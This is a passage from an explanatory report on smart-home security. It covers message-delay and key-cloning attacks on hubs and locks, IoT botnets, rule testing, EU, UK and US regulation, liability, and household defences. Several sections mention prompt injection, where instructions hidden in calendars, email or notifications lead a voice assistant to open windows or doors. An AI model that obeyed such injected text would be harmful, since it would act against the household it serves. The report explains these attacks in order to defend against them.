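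Another household had a rule that locked the front door after it closed, if it was unlocked. The researchers delayed the lock's "unlocked" message until after the "closed" message had arrived. When the door closed, the hub still had it recorded as locked, so the rule did nothing, and the door stayed unlocked all day while the participant was out.

Hubs could reject old messages, but this causes other problems. Alexa silently discarded events from a Ring alarm that arrived more than 30 seconds late, so an attacker could permanently disable a rule that turned off a heater by delaying those events. Time stamps wouldn't have stopped the storm-door attack either, because the trigger was recent and the hub hadn't yet received the "away" message. The hub could lock the door again once that message arrived, but the burglar might already be inside.

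Shorter timeouts would limit how long messages could be delayed, but they would increase traffic and drain batteries faster. One LIFX bulb that sent a "still here" message at least every two seconds used more than 150 megabytes an hour. Google, Ring and SimpliSafe acknowledged the delay problem and planned to reduce it. Researchers are still looking for it in new places, including Germany's smart electricity meters, the subject of *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026).

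### What Matter prevents and leaves open

Matter, the shared smart home standard, blocks many of the simpler ways to forge a report. For example, a stranger who only gets onto the Wi-Fi can't send readings that appear to come from a thermometer. A new device joins only after the owner enters or scans its pairing code and the hub checks that it is a certified product. The hub then issues the device its own certificate for that home, and the two encrypt their messages. Each device keeps a list of who may use it, at one of four levels: view, operate, manage or administer.

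The protection depends on keeping the keys secret. In *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) considered an attacker who spends time alone in the home, such as a landlord, a short-term guest or a controlling partner. They opened a commercial smart plug and found its private key stored without encryption. Copying the plug's memory took about 20 minutes, and their software found the keys in less than five more minutes.

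With the keys, they made a clone that the hub couldn't distinguish from the real plug. At first the hub seemed to pick one of the two at random, which could have alerted the owner. The researchers therefore placed a small computer between the hub and the plug that relayed messages and could change them. Average response time rose from 9.4 to 19.6 milliseconds, an increase too small for a person to notice.

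Researchers copied the identity of a hub, and the copy could operate every device in the home, including devices added after the attacker had left. In their tests the certificates lasted more than ten years by default, so waiting for them to expire would not help the owner. But the hidden computer running the copy has to stay on the home network, so changing the Wi-Fi password should cut it off unless the attacker can learn the new one.

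The test home had only two hubs, a plug, a bulb and some development boards. The researchers ran software on one hub to simulate the theft of its working memory. The attack takes skill and works on one home at a time. A controlling partner who already has an administrator's account wouldn't need it.

Nino and colleagues propose four remedies:

- tie each device's keys to physical features of its chip, so that copied keys don't work elsewhere;
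- encrypt stored keys, or keep them in a secure chip;
- make hubs and devices check each other regularly, and stop owners from overriding a failed check, as many hubs now allow;
- scan the home network for devices that shouldn't be there.

### Break-ins that put a liar on the network

An attacker who wants to delay or forge messages from inside a home network usually needs to take over a device first. Criminals hack huge numbers of devices and gather them into botnets, which are networks that one operator controls remotely. They get into the devices in four main ways.

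Weak passwords are the oldest security weakness in connected devices. Ding and Hu recall the Mirai botnet, which took over more than 600,000 devices that still had common factory passwords. Old software is another weakness. Tom's Hardware's article on the SocksEscort network, *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*, notes that many makers stop updating products after a short time and that few owners know how to install an update.

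Some devices arrive already infected. According to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), criminals used malware preinstalled on the uncertified Android devices that made up the botnet. The security journalist Krebs (2026) described a similar case in November in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*. Google and other companies had concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, was responsible for malware that started when a buyer first switched the box on. The malware, XCPE, rented out the household's internet connection and was used for advertising fraud. Google also found it in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

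The fourth route is the home network itself, which people tend to trust because the router blocks unexpected connections from outside. Residential proxy companies sell access to household internet connections, so a customer's traffic seems to come from somebody's home. Operators of the Kimwolf botnet used a flaw in these services to reach other devices behind the router. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that about two-thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication. In July, the FBI seized internet addresses belonging to one of the proxy companies, NetNut. Google found that NetNut spread through software in smart TVs and streaming boxes.

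| Botnet | Reported size | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | July 2025 |
| SocksEscort | 369,000 devices over about 16 years | March 2026 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Over 3 million devices together | March 2026 |
| NetNut | At least 2 million devices | 2026 |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | November 2026 |

The figure for the four botnets comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), which lists video recorders, web cameras and routers as typical devices. One TV box may carry several kinds of malware, so the rows can overlap and adding them up would give a misleading total. Estimates for a single botnet also vary. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts Aisuru and Kimwolf at one to four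 million devices.

The operators mostly want the devices' internet connections. They use them to flood websites with traffic, fake clicks on advertisements and sell access to other criminals, none of which requires deceiving the household. But a hacked TV box has the position on the home network that a phantom-delay attack needs, and its operator could carry out the attack or sell that access to someone else who would.

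Other intruders want the device itself. In November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of breaking into about 120,000 internet cameras in homes and businesses. Many of the cameras had simple passwords, and some of the suspects had sold intimate footage. ABC News in Australia reported that in May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their loudspeakers. A hijacked loudspeaker could also speak a command to a voice assistant in the same room.

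Police and companies count hacked home devices in the millions, but only a few sensor and audio tricks are known outside laboratories, such as Burger King's advertisement. This is partly because the tricks are harder to detect. A botnet produces traffic that companies can measure, but a deliberately warmed thermometer leaves an ordinary reading in a log, and a burgled household would have little reason to suspect the thermometer. The gap is so large, though, that it probably also reflects which attacks make more money. One flaw in a TV box gives a criminal a million connections to sell, while a laser or a hair dryer gives access to one house. The botnet figures also don't measure how often intruders send false reports, because botnet operators don't need to send them.

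### Separate networks and narrower permissions

A household or maker can put untrusted devices on a separate network, such as a router's guest network. Redirecting traffic, as Fu and colleagues did, works only among devices on the same local network, so a hacked TV box on a guest network couldn't hold back messages from a smoke alarm on the main network or easily attack the cameras there. Attackers could still use the box to rent out the household's internet connection.

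Separating smart home devices from the main network has two main drawbacks. Matter devices announce themselves with messages that normally stay within one network, so a phone on the main network may not find a lamp on another. And putting every device on a single "smart home" network leaves the cheap plug on the same network as the lock, where it can do the most harm.

Permissions for individual devices limit what a hacked device can do directly. A plug without permission to operate the lock can't unlock it. But a false thermometer reading can still open a window, because the thermometer sends only the reading and the hub, which has permission to open the window, sends the command. To prevent this, the hub would have to restrict which devices can trigger which actions. It could let any thermometer control a fan but require a resident's approval before a temperature reading opens a ground-floor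 window.

### Checking and testing the rules

Software can look for dangerous chains before anyone exploits them. *SAFECHAIN* uses model checking, which treats the home as a set of possible states and searches for a sequence of events that leads to a forbidden one. If the forbidden state is "everyone away and a window open", the search could return the sequence "everyone leaves, heater turns on, temperature passes 28 °C, window opens". Adding the presence condition removes that sequence, but the search would find another if the model also included a false "home" message.

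Checking a connected home for unsafe states is difficult because it has so many possible states. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have 2²⁰, or about a million, combined states, and temperatures and times add many more. The result also depends on the model of the home, which has to reflect how much a given heater warms a given room. IoTSafe builds such models from measurements and uses them to predict and block unsafe states while the home is running.

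Automated testing runs the rules in a simulated home and records when something goes wrong. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) simulated one room with seven devices, including a window, a heater and an air conditioner, using outdoor weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model played the resident and decided which devices to switch on or off. Once a minute, the program checked ten safety rules, such as that the window must be closed when everyone is away.

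The home broke four of the ten rules without the simulated resident. Adding the resident made violations of every rule more common, and the window rule, which was not among those four, became one of the three most often broken. Li and colleagues conclude that tests which assume ideal behaviour miss problems that real people cause.

The test doesn't show how real people behave, because the researchers didn't compare the models with people. The three models were also small and dated from 2023. Some of their mistakes may have come from the instructions. For most devices, 1 meant on and 0 meant off, but for the window, 1 meant closed and 0 meant open. A model that set everything to 0 before "leaving home" would therefore have opened the window.

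Li and colleagues simulated careless residents but not attackers. A tester could use the same method to feed a household's rules a false temperature, a late "away" message or a phantom device and see which doors and windows open. That would test the rules people actually use, unlike IoTMon's count of apps or the botnet figures.

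## What security rules require of makers and what households can do

Makers could test their products with false readings, hidden commands and hostile messages before selling them. The main security rules for connected home products in the EU, the UK and the US don't specifically require makers to guard against any of these attacks. The EU's new rules are the broadest and may cover some of these attacks from December 2027.

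### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost all connected hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. The requirements for the products themselves apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

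The reporting duty also covers older products, even those the maker no longer supports, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard that cites European Commission guidance from July 2026. The product requirements don't cover anything that reached the market before the 2027 date unless the maker substantially modifies it afterwards, so a smart speaker bought this Christmas may never have to meet them.

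Makers will have to assess the risks to each product and protect its data and commands "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". That wording fits prompt injection quite well, because an owner who asks about the calendar hasn't authorised the assistant to open a window. It could also cover commands hidden in ultrasound or laser light, especially since makers must limit the ways attackers can get in, including through a product's external interfaces. The wording fits less well when somebody warms a thermometer with a hair dryer, because nobody alters the data. Any duty to prevent this would rest on the general risk assessment, in which a maker might judge the danger too small to matter. No court has tested these readings yet.

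The Act lists voice assistants for the home, smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms as "important" products, which face stricter checks. Makers can certify these products without an outside body only if they follow approved standards, so protection against hidden audio and injected text depends heavily on whether those standards cover them. Ordinary thermometers aren't on the list, even though a household can set a rule that opens a window based on a thermometer's reading. The Act also covers the maker's own servers when a product needs them to work, which should include the servers that interpret speech for a smart speaker.

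Makers will also have to tell buyers when security updates will end and warn them of foreseeable uses that could create significant risks. For example, a maker might have to tell owners not to put a speaker beside a window.

Some EU security requirements have applied to wireless products since 1 August 2025, according to Kiwa's *UK Introduces Security Regime for Connectable Products*. One of the standards that support them requires protection against replayed network traffic, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024), but not against a recording of the owner's voice played to a microphone.

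### Passwords and update periods in the UK

The UK's rules are much narrower. They have three security requirements for makers, which Comsure's *UK Regulations* lists:

- no universal default or easily guessable passwords;
- published information on how to report a security problem;
- a published minimum period for security updates.

Makers have to state how long they will provide updates, but the law doesn't set a minimum. A speaker that accepts commands from a laser, a stranger or a cloned voice can still meet all three of the law's requirements. The Office for Product Safety and Standards has enforced them since 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*.

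A maker can also satisfy the UK's security requirements by meeting certain standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. One of these is EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, published by the European standards body ETSI. The standard, whose current edition dates from September 2024, applies to speakers, locks, cameras and smoke detectors and has a clause called "Validate input data". The Art of Service's *ETSI EN 303 645* paraphrases the clause as a duty to check the length, structure and content of data that users enter or that devices and services exchange.

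A check of that kind should reject an impossible temperature, like the thermocouple's reading below absolute zero. It would probably accept a false 29 °C, or the sentence "open the window", because both are normal inputs. In the introduction to a June 2024 draft, ETSI describes its aim as protection against "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as guessable passwords. It sets aside sophisticated attacks and those that need sustained physical access, which excludes most signal injection. A command shouted through a letterbox is an elementary attack, but it would also pass the check.

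### The American label

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer products, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It has had a slow start. UL, the company that first led the programme, withdrew in December 2025, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027, but the FCC hasn't settled which security controls products must have.

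The public can comment until 23 December 2026 on a proposal to make manufacturers renew their certification every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The other questions listed in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) concern matters such as the label's design and complaint handling.

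The best guide to the eventual controls is a set of criteria that NIST, the US standards agency, calls foundational to the label. *Profile of the IoT Core Baseline for Consumer IoT Products* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2022) recommends that a product check that data passing between its parts "match specified definitions of format and content". This check has the same weakness as ETSI's clause. The profile also recommends that developers document the range of acceptable values for each expected input, along with known potential misuses. A developer who had to write down which sounds a microphone should accept might think of ultrasound, but could document that misuse without preventing it.

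UL had also proposed five types of threat for the label to address. Consumer Reports (2025) lists them as harm to individuals, harm to the device, command and control attacks, data mining and compromise of the manufacturer. A lock that opens for a cloned voice could count as harm to individuals, but the list does not mention false inputs.

### Where the EU's AI Act stops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, cybersecurity measures against adversarial examples, which it calls "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or use, a description that fits prompt injection reasonably well.

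Few home devices are high-risk under the Act. A system usually qualifies either by serving a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or by being a safety component of a product that an outside body must check under certain EU product laws. An assistant that controls lamps and heating normally does neither. The list includes some biometric systems but excludes those that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as a face lock does. A doorbell that picks out familiar faces from a distance is a less certain case.

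### Who pays for the loss

No reported court case seems to have settled who is liable when someone deceives a home device, so the answer depends on general product law. In the EU, the 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and data loss that a defective product causes. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and an attacker's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

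A resident whose pipes burst because an attacker gave the heating false inputs could have a claim. One who was burgled after a false input opened a window might not, because the directive covers damaged or destroyed property and doesn't clearly include stolen goods. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as the cost of an order triggered by a television. The victim has to show that the product was defective, which would be hard for a thermostat that responded to a hair dryer, since people expect thermostats to respond to heat. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. This would be difficult to show for ultrasonic commands, which researchers described in 2017.

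Once the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements apply, consumer organisations will be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. In the US, a maker that uses the FCC's label could still face product-liability claims under state law, because the FCC declined to protect label users from them.

A burgled household will probably turn to its insurer before the lock's manufacturer. Some home policies cover theft only if there are signs of forced entry, and a smart lock opened by a false command shows none. Owners can ask their insurer about this before relying on the lock.

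### Household measures in order of benefit

The order reflects how many attacks each measure limits, how much harm those attacks could do and whether criminals already use them. It is a judgement, since nobody has compared these measures in real homes.

1. **Keep locks, garage doors and purchases off unconfirmed voice control.** This limits the harm from strangers at the letterbox, recordings, cloned voices, ultrasound, lasers and hidden text, because it blocks the result however the command arrives. The owner should require confirmation on a phone, or at least a PIN, and then try the command to check that the assistant asks for it, including for any door set up as an ordinary switch. Automation rules that open doors or windows need the same care. The cost is having to reach for a phone or a key with full hands, or to say a PIN aloud.

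2. **Update devices, and retire those that no longer receive updates.** This makes it harder for criminals to add a device to a botnet or use it to delay other devices' messages. Updating takes little effort if it is automatic, but retiring a camera that still works costs money and creates waste. A household that can't replace a device yet can move it to a separate network. Before buying, it is worth checking the date on which support ends, which makers must already publish in the UK.

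3. **Keep a manual override.** Besides the inside knob that lets residents out, a door needs some way in from outside, and heating needs a control on the wall. This doesn't prevent any attack, but it limits the harm from a false reading or a jammed sensor. The cost is small. Someone has to carry a key or leave one with a neighbour, and a lock with a keyhole remains open to ordinary lock-picking.

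4. **Limit which accounts an assistant can read.** An assistant that can't see email, calendars or notifications can't follow instructions hidden in them. The owner loses spoken reminders and summaries, which may be the main reason for having the assistant. A compromise is to let only known senders add calendar events and to stop the assistant reading notifications aloud. Another is to keep the calendar connected and disconnect windows and heaters. The known attacks of this kind are demonstrations, so this step ranks below updates.

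5. **Move speakers away from windows and the front door.** A laser needs a clear view of the microphone, and a shouted command gets weaker with distance. In open air a voice loses about 12 decibels between one metre and four, though echoes make the difference smaller indoors. Leaving space around the speaker also makes self-issued commands less likely to work. The speaker may end up in a less convenient spot and hear its owner less well. Muting the microphones before going out protects an empty house, as long as somebody remembers to do it.

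These measures do much less against a controlling partner who lives in the home or has an administrator's account. The remedy is to remove their access to every account and hub and change the Wi-Fi password. The partner will probably notice and may react dangerously, so it is safer to plan the change with a domestic abuse service first.
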